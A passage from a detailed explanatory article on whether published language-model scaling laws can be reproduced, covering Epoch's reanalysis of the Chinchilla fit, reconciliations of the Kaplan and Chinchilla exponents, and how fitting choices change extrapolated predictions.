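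Early stopping explains the rest. If each refit starts from the same points and stops after a little progress, the refits end up close together regardless of which runs are in the sample. The width of the interval then depends mostly on the stopping rule and hardly at all on the uncertainty in the data.

Readers could have found inconsistencies in the parametric fit without any data. The exponents for N and D must add up to one, so an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the N exponent implies 0.545 to 0.546 for the D exponent, but the paper reports 0.542 to 0.543. The estimate for the N exponent, 0.46, also lies outside its own interval, as does the more precise value of 0.4565.

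### The tokens-per-parameter ratio at Chinchilla's budget

Chinchilla's training budget was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing the formula for the best token count by the formula for the best model size gives the best ratio at any budget:

$$\frac{D_{opt}}{N_{opt}} = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha-\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

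Here C/6 is 9.8 × 10²². The two factors work out as follows:

| Coefficients | First factor | Second factor | Tokens per parameter | Best size | Best token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 0.553 | 167.9 | 92.8 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion |
| Original, fuller values | 0.591 | 100.1 | 59.2 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Refit | 69.9 | 0.263 | 18.4 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion |

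A few lost digits matter so much because the second factor raises a number near 10²³ to an exponent that depends on the small difference between α and β. Increasing that exponent by 0.01 multiplies the ratio by 1.7. Rounding increases the exponent from 0.087 to 0.097, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between 59 and 93.

Besiroglu and colleagues give ratios of about 70 for the original fit and 20 for their own. They don't tie either number to a specific compute budget, and the ratio changes slowly with compute. The fuller original coefficients give 70 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the refitted ones give 20 at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so both figures are compatible with the table.

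DeepMind's own estimates already conflicted. At the budget of the earlier Gopher model, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best size as 67 billion parameters by Approach 1, 63 billion by Approach 2 and 40 billion by the parametric fit. The 40-billion estimate implies 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. They built Chinchilla close in size to the first two estimates, so the faulty fit did little harm to the model.

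Following the faulty fit would have wasted fairly little compute, because loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and training data. By the refitted formula, a model built to the fuller original coefficients would have wasted about 11 per cent of its compute, and one built to the printed coefficients about 20 per cent.

Forecasts of data demand are much more sensitive. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the fuller original coefficients imply 39 trillion tokens and the refit implies 16 trillion. But the refit is far from certain at this scale. Besiroglu and colleagues' interval for 10²⁶ FLOP and above runs from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which at 10²⁶ FLOP means 8 to 26 trillion tokens. The original estimate of 39 trillion is well outside that range.

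### Work that had used the faulty coefficients

The original numbers had two years to spread. Besiroglu and colleagues list several projects that relied on them:

- Sardana and colleagues used them to work out how much smaller a model should be when its developer also has to pay for running it.
- Faiz and colleagues used them to weigh a model's loss against the carbon emissions from training it.
- Corrêa and colleagues used them to choose the size and training time of a small open model, TeenyTinyLlama.
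- The blogger nostalgebraist used them in *chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular post arguing that AI companies might run out of training data.

Epoch's own researchers had also used them. One project put an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers, a direct input to forecasts of AI progress. Others examined the trade-off between using compute to train a model and using it to run one, and how to predict benchmark scores. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that many such results might need revising.

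How much each result changes depends on how it used the formula. Loss predictions within the range of DeepMind's runs should barely change if the author used the coefficients with more digits, though most people presumably copied the printed ones. Results that depend on the floor E, or on the value of extra data far beyond that range, could change a lot.

### A disputed axis

The Epoch team released their digitised data, the code that extracted it and a notebook that reruns the fit, so others could check their work. Within two weeks, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code (2024), reported an error in the extraction.

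The blogger had read the coordinates directly from the PDF. The compute values matched Epoch's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10 per cent because the two had set the scale of the axis differently. The blogger assumed that a dashed line DeepMind had labelled 40B was at exactly 40 billion parameters, while the Epoch team used the positions of the labels.

Epoch turned out to be right. Besiroglu replied that the line was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion and that DeepMind had rounded the label. The blogger then checked a second panel of the same figure, which put the line at 39.554 billion, and updated the post. The coordinates in Epoch's code also put the dashed line at 39.55 billion, and the labels for 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters are evenly spaced, as they should be on a logarithmic axis. Epoch's code treats the line as 40 billion, but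 this changes the model sizes in the data by less than 1 per cent.

The post still lists "corrected" coefficients, which rest on the 40 billion assumption and are best ignored, though they happen to show how much a 10 per cent error in model size would matter. In the blogger's bootstrap, A fell from 482 to 370 and α from 0.35 to 0.33. E went from 1.82 to 1.80 and β stayed at 0.37, so the two coefficients on which Epoch and DeepMind disagreed most hardly changed.

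### The five dropped runs

One weakness of the reanalysis got less attention. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit with the five odd runs included and wrote that their main conclusions were unchanged and the best ratio was 25.6 tokens per parameter. But the coefficients in the same appendix (A = 463.3, B = 12,530, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452) give a ratio of about 6 at Chinchilla's compute budget. They give 25.6 only at around 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/30,000 of that budget.

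The appendix also lists the exponent for N as 0.512, the same as in the fit without the five runs. The coefficients beside it imply 0.567, so someone probably copied the number from the earlier table.

The claim that DeepMind's coefficients were wrong holds with or without the five runs, but the agreement with 20 tokens per parameter depends on leaving them out. There is a decent case for excluding them, since no one would plan a real training run with 0.4 tokens per parameter and the formula evidently doesn't describe such runs well. Including them also makes the fit very unstable, with a standard error for B of about 61,650, nearly five times the estimate. Still, 2 per cent of the data shouldn't change the main recommendation by a factor of three, and only DeepMind can say what happened in those runs.

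*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, a Meta-led paper, fitted the formula to Epoch's digitised runs in 2026 and got almost the same coefficients as Epoch, including α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. These imply about 18 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget. Because the paper used Epoch's data and left out the same number of outliers, the agreement confirms the fitting but not the data.

### How robust is the advice to use 20 tokens per parameter?

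Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked the reported sizes of the 50 models in DeepMind's list. They used a standard formula to recalculate each size from the architecture details in the same list, such as the number of layers and the width. All 50 results differed from the reported sizes, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent.

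They then looked for a formula that would reproduce DeepMind's reported model sizes. Counting five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of the usual four matched 44 of the 50 models, but they couldn't establish which count was right. So they ran Epoch's fitting code with all three sets of sizes. None of the five coefficients changed significantly, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20. For every tenfold increase in compute, that ratio fell by about 1.2 with the reported sizes and about 0.6 with the standard formula.

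Schaeffer and colleagues next deliberately distorted the model sizes to see what would overturn the result. Multiplying every size by the same number didn't change the exponents and mostly changed the coefficient A. The best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted up or down, but it stayed roughly constant across compute budgets. Random noise mainly widened the confidence intervals.

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters distorted the fit more. The adjustments went up to about 40 million parameters, which is nearly the size of the smallest model (42 million) but negligible for the largest (about 15 billion). Across this range, α went from 0.20 to 0.48, while β showed no clear trend. With β at 0.366, the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters would halve with every tenfold increase in compute at the lowest α and grow by over a third at the highest.

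This kind of error is realistic because researchers disagree about whether to count embedding parameters, which make up about 39 per cent of the total in the smallest Chinchilla model and about 1 per cent in the largest. Understating the parameter counts of large models and overstating those of small ones, or the reverse, also skewed the ratio.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on Chinchilla. This seems right for the ratio of tokens to parameters near the compute budgets that DeepMind studied. But their tests change only the model sizes and take the losses as given, so they can't detect a problem with the losses or the missing runs. The tests also don't show that the formula is safe for long extrapolations, where Epoch's interval of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is a better guide to the uncertainty.

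### What each kind of release would have exposed

What would an outsider have needed in order to find each problem in 2022, and to explain it?

| Problem | Enough to notice it | Needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents rounded too far | The printed paper, whose formula and text disagree about the best model size | Full-precision coefficients |
| Intervals too narrow | The printed paper | Analysis code |
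| Coefficients short of the best fit | A run table | Analysis code |
| Model sizes that don't match the architectures | The printed list of models | Training code |
| Five runs with very high losses | A run table | Training code and logs |

A table of the training runs would have been enough to expose the most important error. Anyone who refitted the law to it with an optimiser that converged properly would have got a lower total penalty than DeepMind's coefficients give, which would have proved that the published fit wasn't the best one. Because the table would have contained exact losses, nobody could have blamed the difference on digitising error. The table still wouldn't have been enough to identify the cause, since the Epoch team had a good substitute for it and both of the explanations they considered were wrong.

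Releasing the analysis code alone might have helped less than one would expect. A reviewer would have seen a program that averages penalties, which is mathematically correct and very common. The harm appears only when someone runs the code on the data and compares the result with one from a stricter stopping rule. With both the code and the data, that comparison would have taken minutes.

A release would have made checking easier, but it would not necessarily have led to a quick correction, because someone still had to want to check. The figure and the inconsistent intervals were public for two years before the Epoch team published their reanalysis.

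DeepMind doesn't appear to have released the run table, even after Borgeaud confirmed the error. The 2026 refit by the Meta-led team still used points taken from the figure. The full table would show what the 155 or more missing runs look like, whether the five odd losses are genuine, and how much the intervals narrow when all the runs are included.

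## Have other published scaling laws been reproduced?

Outsiders have checked only a few other scaling laws, with mixed results. The longest dispute is over the law that Chinchilla replaced. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about C^0.50. With ten times the compute, the best model under Kaplan's exponent is 5.4 times as large and trains on 1.9 times as much text, while under Chinchilla's both increase 3.2 times. At Chinchilla's compute budget, Kaplan's law applied without adjustment gives about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion and 1.4 trillion.

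Chinchilla's better test results showed which study's advice worked, but not why the two studies disagreed. Neither team released code or run data, so outsiders had to train new models or simulate the old ones to find out.

### Retraining Kaplan's models

Kaplan's law has two versions. The raw runs, most of which used batches of about 524,000 tokens, gave an exponent of 0.88. A batch is the text a model processes between adjustments, and batches this large waste compute on small models. Kaplan and colleagues therefore estimated how much compute each result would have taken with smaller batches, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

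In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) first reproduced the raw result, then corrected the setup step by step. They analysed more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two public web-text datasets: OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's training data, and RefinedWeb, which resembles about half of Chinchilla's. The table gives the exponent for N at each step, with 95 per cent intervals. The last column shows how much the best tokens-per-parameter ratio varied across compute budgets.

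| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb | Best ratio, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.864 (0.82 to 0.90) | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 (0.66 to 0.72) | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.603 (0.57 to 0.63) | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 (0.54 to 0.61) | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | 10 to 39 |
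| Optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 (0.49 to 0.54) | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan's team left the embedding parameters out of the parameter count, N, because this gave cleaner curves. They also left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction, probably because it shared its weights with the embeddings. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but running the last layer accounts for much of a small model's compute. Omitting it understates compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest. Small models then appear to have far fewer parameters and use far less compute than they do, so the best model size seems to grow more steeply with compute.

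Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. For small models, this was about as long as the ideal training run, or longer. They needed extra tokens to finish it, so the best token count was too high for small models and grew too slowly from there. Porian and colleagues instead used as many warmup tokens as the model had parameters.

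Learning-rate decay explained little of the disagreement, contrary to what Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.50 without any decay. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split of compute.

With Kaplan's batch size, the best small models train for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size.

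On RefinedWeb, counting the last layer lowers the exponent by 0.13, and the warmup and optimiser corrections lower it by about 0.10 each. These shares could depend on the order of the corrections, but one experiment suggests that the optimiser's share doesn't depend on it much. With tuned settings but Kaplan's counting and warmup, the exponent was 0.717, which is 0.12 below the raw result. This is close to Kaplan's adjusted value of 0.73, as expected, since Kaplan's adjustment was meant to remove the effect of batch size.

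The final setup also extrapolates well. The largest budget in its fit was about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At Chinchilla's budget, which was some 23,000 times larger, the fitted law predicts a model size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

One weakness is that Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla made famous, which could have biased their result towards that ratio. They estimated from their tuning runs that the effect was small, but they didn't tune every combination of model size and training length. They also used far less compute than Chinchilla did.

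Porian and colleagues released their data, analysis code and checkpoints, so others could test the result. Li and colleagues used a different method, fitting the full Chinchilla formula to Porian and colleagues' training runs, and also got a law close to Chinchilla's.

The compute for all this was cheap. At 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, each experiment with a fixed learning-rate schedule took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 90 dollars. The main experiments and the tuning together cost around 1,000 dollars by this estimate, though the real bill was probably higher because small models use chips inefficiently. The disagreement still lasted two years after the Chinchilla paper. If Kaplan's team had released a table of its runs with the width of each model, anyone could have made the last-layer correction without training anything. In Porian and colleagues' runs, that correction removes between a third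 and a half of the gap.

### Simulating Kaplan's study from Chinchilla's formula

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained much of the difference between the two laws without training a model. They used the formula fitted to Chinchilla's runs to calculate what exponent a team would have found if it had counted parameters as Kaplan's team did and studied models of the same sizes.

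Their argument depends on how embeddings grow. A model's embedding parameters increase in proportion to its width. If its depth increases in proportion to its width too, the other parameters grow as the cube of the width. The total is therefore

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{ne}} + \omega N_{\text{ne}}^{1/3}$$

where N_ne is the number of non-embedding parameters and ω is about 47,500 for Chinchilla's models. A model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has another 4.7 million in its embeddings, while one with 1 billion has only about 47 million more. From the smaller model to the larger, the non-embedding count rises 1,000-fold and the total rises only about 180-fold.

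Pearce and Song put this expression into the Chinchilla formula and worked out the best size for a given amount of non-embedding compute. The result isn't a single power law. The exponent for N_ne is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+\alpha/3}\ \text{ for very small models}, \qquad \frac{\beta}{\beta+\alpha}\ \text{ for very large ones}$$

With the refitted Chinchilla coefficients, these exponents come to 0.76 and 0.51. In between, the exponent rises to about 0.98 and then falls. It peaks near 2 million non-embedding parameters, where embeddings make up about three quarters of the model. A researcher who fits a straight line through the small models will therefore get an exponent well above 0.5, even if Chinchilla's formula is exactly right.

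To estimate that number, they simulated 20 models across Kaplan's range, from 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the refitted coefficients and 0.74 with DeepMind's originals. DeepMind's coefficients are faulty but give the exponent closer to Kaplan's 0.73, so a match to the second decimal place is weak evidence here.

They then trained five models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, as a check. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embeddings were excluded. Switching from a learning-rate schedule like Kaplan's to one like Chinchilla's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, the opposite of what Hoffmann and colleagues had expected.

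Pearce and Song also looked at how quickly loss falls with compute, which matters more to many forecasters than the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues had reported that loss falls as C^−0.057, with no floor. In Chinchilla's formula, the part of the loss above the floor E falls as C^−0.155 with the original coefficients and C^−0.178 with the refitted ones. When Pearce and Song generated losses from Chinchilla's formula and fitted them in Kaplan's way, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069, close to Kaplan's. The two laws describe similar losses for small models but diverge when extrapolated, because Kaplan's curve approaches zero while Chinchilla's levels off at E.

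### Where the two explanations differ

Both papers conclude that Kaplan's way of counting was the largest cause, that learning-rate decay wasn't the explanation, and that an exponent near 0.5 is right. Both also find that tuning the learning rate matters. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, choosing the best rate for each size lowered the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49.

The two papers differ on how much the counting explains. In Pearce and Song's training runs, it shifts the exponent by 0.25, enough to cover the whole gap between Chinchilla and Kaplan's adjusted law. In Porian and colleagues' runs, it shifts the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, and warmup and tuning account for the rest. Pearce and Song don't identify the warmup problem.

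Model size is probably part of the reason. Pearce and Song's smallest model has 0.8 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so nearly all of its parameters must be embeddings. Porian and colleagues' smallest model has 5 million parameters, and they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song, roughly matching Kaplan's team. Their estimate is therefore the better guide in general. But Kaplan's team also trained models with as few as 768 non-embedding parameters, so how parameters were counted could have mattered more in the original study than in the reproduction.

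Kaplan's runs did have the warmup problem. Porian and colleagues point to a figure in the 2020 paper in which, at many budgets, the best number of training steps is close to or below the 3,000 warmup steps. Measuring how much each cause contributed would require Kaplan's run table. The counting and warmup problems may also have affected other work. According to Porian and colleagues, a later OpenAI study of images and other kinds of data had both problems, and it found exponents close to Kaplan's adjusted value.

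### A failed attempt to fit Kaplan's formula

Li and colleagues tried to fit Kaplan's formula for loss without retraining Kaplan's models. But the fitted law always implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point, even when they varied many details of the fitting. They suggest that "severe under-reporting" of training and fitting details in Kaplan's 2020 paper may partly explain this.

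Under-reporting may well have contributed, but there is another possible cause. The formula in the 2020 paper is

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are the coefficients. Li and colleagues print it with both fractions upside down, as N/N_c and D/D_c. This changes the answer completely. If loss is to fall as N and D grow, the inverted formula puts the best split of compute at an extreme, with either almost no data or almost no model. The correct version has an ordinary best split, in which N grows as C^0.56 with the published exponents. (Kaplan and colleagues derived their 0.73 separately, using the number of training steps.) The inversion may be only a misprint. If it is also in the fitting code, it could explain the single data point, and anyone can check because Li and colleagues released the code.

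Kaplan's formula is awkward to fit even in its correct form, because N_c and D_c are in the tens of trillions and the exponents are below 0.1. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports 900 fits of it, and in 183 of them the optimiser left N_c and D_c within a millionth of a starting value and adjusted only the exponents. Li and colleagues' failure to reproduce Kaplan's original fit is therefore weak evidence against it, especially as they had to use other people's runs and their own.

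### Llama 3 and a second reading of Chinchilla

The clearest successful reproduction is of Meta's Llama 3 scaling law. Meta published an IsoFLOP figure but no table of runs, so Czech and colleagues digitised the points with the method that Besiroglu and colleagues had used on Chinchilla. The IsoFLOP fit to the Llama 3 points gave an exponent of 0.5368 for the number of tokens, matching Meta's reported 0.537 to three decimal places.

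Fewer things could go wrong in this check than in the Chinchilla refit, because the parabolas and straight line in an IsoFLOP fit have exact solutions and need no optimiser that might stop early. The match shows that Meta's exponent follows from the plotted points, but not that new training runs would produce the same losses or that the parabola method is the best choice. Other methods give a noticeably different split of compute from the same points.

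*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) also extracted data from Chinchilla's figures, recovering 115 points from a plot with loss on one axis. Reading loss from an axis avoids the colour scale that limited the precision of Epoch's data. The refit gives an exponent for N of about 0.50. Its interval is about 0.045 wide, almost the same width that Besiroglu and colleagues found and over 40 times as wide as the published one.

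The same paper offers a different explanation for the published interval. An interval that narrow appears when each bootstrap refit starts from the best fit instead of from scratch. This could plausibly explain the interval, but DeepMind's coefficients also missed the best fit, and an optimiser that stops early explains both problems.

### The law for repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues' law for training on repeated text did badly in a reanalysis, and their public data let outsiders find out why. The law replaces the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count:

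$$\hat{D} = U\left(1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and R* sets how fast the repeats lose value. The first few repeats are worth almost as much as new text, but all the repeats together can never be worth more than R* times the original text. A similar expression discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that a team short of data should favour smaller models and more passes.

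Lovelace and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla coefficients. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted these to points scraped from DeepMind's results on C4, a public collection of text, rather than to their own runs. Both teams used C4, but they prepared the text differently and used different training code.

The 29 runs that used the text only once are the cleanest test because they involve no repetition. The borrowed coefficients explained 71 per cent of the variation in their losses, and refitted ones explained 99 per cent. Across all 182 runs, refitting raised the share of variation explained by the full law from 79 to 93 per cent.

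Refitting also reversed the recommendation, which is now to use larger models and fewer passes over the text. With the borrowed coefficients, a model's effective size can never exceed about 6.3 times the size that suits the unique text. The refit raises that ceiling to more than 3,000 times, so extra parameters count almost in full.

Lovelace and colleagues had a reason to look for this error, because their rival law also favours larger models. But the refit uses Muennighoff and colleagues' own formula and runs, and anyone can repeat it. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that the reanalysis was possible only because the data and experimental details were public.

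In three settings, they also trained the model that each law recommended, and the larger model, trained for fewer passes, predicted text better every time. This evidence is a little weaker because they used one learning rate for every model size, which may have hurt the smaller models' performance. Li and colleagues found that their 12-million-parameter models needed a rate four times as high as their 1-billion-parameter models.

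Bryant and Liu fitted a different formula to the runs on repeated text. They estimated the floor on the loss at 2.11, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.90 to 2.29. Lovelace and colleagues' fit of the ordinary Chinchilla formula gives 1.90, at the bottom of that interval. Public data made both fits possible, but it is still unsettled how much more training could reduce the loss.

### Other tests of Chinchilla's exponent

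Several teams have tested Chinchilla's exponent by training their own models, and most of their results are close to it. One of two exceptions that Porian and colleagues describe comes from DeepSeek, whose researchers got an exponent near Chinchilla's on their main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2. They attributed the difference to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2, with an interval whose upper end is 0.54. They suspect that DeepSeek's models saw some of the text more than once, because the dataset has only about 30 billion tokens. DeepSeek's runs aren't public, so outsiders can't easily test this.

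The other exception is MiniCPM, a Chinese project whose researchers found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters was well above Chinchilla's. They attributed this to improvements in model design since 2022 and cited Meta's Llama 2 as a similar case. But Porian and colleagues used most of Llama 2's design changes and still got a law very close to Chinchilla's. The cause of the difference remains unclear.

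Li and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters, and got results close to Chinchilla's under some fitting choices but not others. The standard parametric fit to the final losses did not give a close match. The match improved when they required α and β to be equal, and sometimes when they added losses from partway through training. This only weakly confirms Chinchilla's law, because the result depends on the fit, and setting α equal to β forces the exponent for N to be exactly 0.5.

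### The checks so far

These checks can't be used to estimate a failure rate for scaling research, because outsiders mostly chose studies that were famous, disputed or easy to check, and checks that find errors are probably more likely to be published. Several checks also concern the same two studies. The table includes two reruns of released code, and both succeeded.

| Study | What it had released | Type of check | Result |
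|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Paper only | Retraining by Porian and colleagues | Both of Kaplan's exponents roughly recur; corrections bring the raw one down to about 0.50 |
| Kaplan | Paper only | Simulation and tiny retraining by Pearce and Song | Kaplan's counting alone gives 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Kaplan's loss formula | Paper only | Fits to other runs by Li and colleagues | No sensible fit; cause unclear |
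| Chinchilla | Paper only | Reanalysis of digitised data by Besiroglu and colleagues | Coefficients and intervals wrong; exponent near 0.5 holds |
| Chinchilla | Paper only | Retraining by Porian and colleagues | Exponent recurs, at 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Llama 3 | Finished models, but no run table | Reanalysis of digitised data by Czech and colleagues | Exponent recovered: 0.5368 against 0.537 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' law for repeated text | Code, run data and checkpoints | Reanalysis by Lovelace and colleagues | Borrowed coefficients fit poorly; advice reverses |
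| Porian and colleagues | Code, run data and checkpoints | Reanalysis by Li and colleagues | Similar law from a different method |
| Epoch's refit of Chinchilla | Code and digitised data | Rerun with other parameter counts by Schaeffer and colleagues | Coefficients barely change |
| *Prescriptive Scaling of LM Capabilities* | Code and data | Rerun by an outsider | Six results within 0.0005 of the published values |

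## Do analysts with the same data arrive at the same coefficients?

Analysts with the same data often arrive at different coefficients, even when nobody makes a mistake. Czech and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to 217 of the digitised Chinchilla runs, using three different penalties for the gap between predicted and observed loss. The last two columns below, calculated from each fit's coefficients, give the best tokens-per-parameter ratio at Chinchilla's budget and the compute needed to reduce the loss to 1.95.

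| Penalty | E | α | β | Exponent for N | Tokens per parameter | FLOP for a loss of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the loss | 1.905 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.567 | 6.2 | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Squared error in the log of the loss | 1.893 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 7.6 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Huber loss | 1.827 | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.557 | 7.0 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

All three penalties are defensible. Squared error suits noise of a constant size, the logarithm suits noise that grows with the loss, and the Huber loss limits the influence of botched runs. The three fits imply similar splits of compute, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.95 differ 36-fold.

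The ratios of 6 to 8 are also well below the 18 from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, probably because the two analyses used different rows. Czech and colleagues kept the runs below 10²¹ FLOP, apparently including five odd runs that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped. With those five restored, the earlier refit also gives about 6, so in this dataset a few rows affect the ratio more than the penalty does.

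### Changing one choice at a time

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of such choices. They refitted the digitised Chinchilla runs, Porian and colleagues' runs, and runs of their own. They used Chinchilla's parametric fit as the baseline and changed one choice at a time. They show most effects as plotted curves, so the descriptions in the last column are approximate.

| Choice | What they compared | Effect on the predicted best split |
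|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (own runs) | The best rate for each run, one fixed rate, or all rates | Very large |
| Largest models | All sizes, or only those up to about 100 million parameters | Large on their own runs |
| Tokens-per-parameter range | All ratios, only 18 and below, or only 22 and above | Large |
| Parameter count | Embeddings in or out of N | Large on Porian and colleagues' runs, and growing with scale |
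| Formula | α and β free, or forced to be equal | Large on two of the three datasets |
| Starting points | Five ways of choosing them | Large on some datasets, small on others |
| Checkpoints | Final losses only, or losses from partway through training too | Unpredictable, though the fits were sometimes steadier |
| Penalty | Four types | Moderate |
| Optimiser | L-BFGS, three alternatives, and different settings | Usually small, with unexplained exceptions |
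| Compute count | Embeddings in or out of C, or C = 6ND | Almost none |

The choices that mattered most were mainly which runs to include in the fit and how to count their parameters. An analyst who knows only the optimiser and the penalty therefore knows fairly little about what produced a result.

Li and colleagues list 74 combinations of model size and training length for their own runs. Only eight of these use models above 100 million parameters, and only one uses the 1-billion-parameter model. Removing those eight combinations still caused what Li and colleagues call a major shift in the predicted ratio. A long extrapolation depends heavily on the largest runs, which are also the most expensive to repeat.

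The learning-rate test shows how a good fit can be misleading. A fixed rate of 0.001, the best for the 1-billion-parameter model, gave the lowest fitting loss. But the smallest models needed a rate four times as high, so the curve closely fit results from small models that were poorly trained.

The optimiser's starting point also affected the coefficients. On the digitised Chinchilla runs, an optimiser that started from DeepMind's published coefficients returned almost the same values, although the full grid of 4,500 starts found a better fit. An outsider who started from the published values could therefore have appeared to confirm a faulty result. Li and colleagues suggest that optimisers in practice move the coefficients only slightly from their starting values, and recommend a dense search for that reason.

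Li and colleagues mostly compare their refits with the published Chinchilla law, which is a weak test of correctness. On their own runs, the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's, and starting from only the best grid point gave the closest. The less thorough search isn't necessarily better, because their models may follow a different law, or their 74 combinations may be too few to determine one.

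### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Mlodozeniec and Frei show that even when two analysts use the same rows, formula and penalty, the data may not determine a single set of coefficients. Very different sets can fit almost equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

Their clearest example uses ten synthetic losses at budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The underlying loss falls as C^−0.47 up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and as C^−0.33 after that, with 2 per cent random noise. To these points they fitted a simple law with three coefficients:

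$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Fits from two different starting points had fitting losses that differed by less than 0.12 per cent, and the better fit was within 0.02 per cent of the best possible. Within the range of the data, an analyst would have no real reason to prefer either fit. But at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 300 times the largest budget in the data, one curve predicts a loss that the other predicts at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 74.6-fold difference in compute.

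Mlodozeniec and Frei also found that predictions at 3 × 10²³ FLOP ranged from 0.120 to 0.239 across all fits within 1 per cent of the best. They designed the data to be ambiguous, so the example shows that predictions can vary this much, but not how often they do.

The true curve isn't in that range at all. Extending the second power law, with the values in the paper's appendix, gives

$$2.472\left(\frac{3\times10^{23}}{1.691\times10^{18}}\right)^{-0.331} \approx 0.045$$

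The fits go wrong because their formula cannot represent a change of slope, so the floor E flattens the curve instead. An alert analyst could have noticed this from the best fitting loss, 5.92 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to an average miss of about 6 per cent, far more than the noise would produce. The range of 0.120 to 0.239 measures how much the near-best fits of one formula differ, not whether the formula is right.

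Mlodozeniec and Frei then turned to four real datasets:

- 123 digitised IsoFLOP runs from Chinchilla.
- 133 digitised runs from Llama 3.
- 149 runs from an Apple study, with models of up to 17 billion parameters.
- 81 runs from Delphi, an open scaling suite.

One research team fitted the five-coefficient Chinchilla formula to each dataset from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well, and picked the sets that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute budget, with 20 tokens per parameter. The two sets' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

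These gaps are harder to interpret than the synthetic one. The search for the extremes was not exhaustive, so the true gaps could be wider. But the standard fits weren't the best possible, so the search accepted some alternatives that a better optimiser would have ruled out. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starts found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

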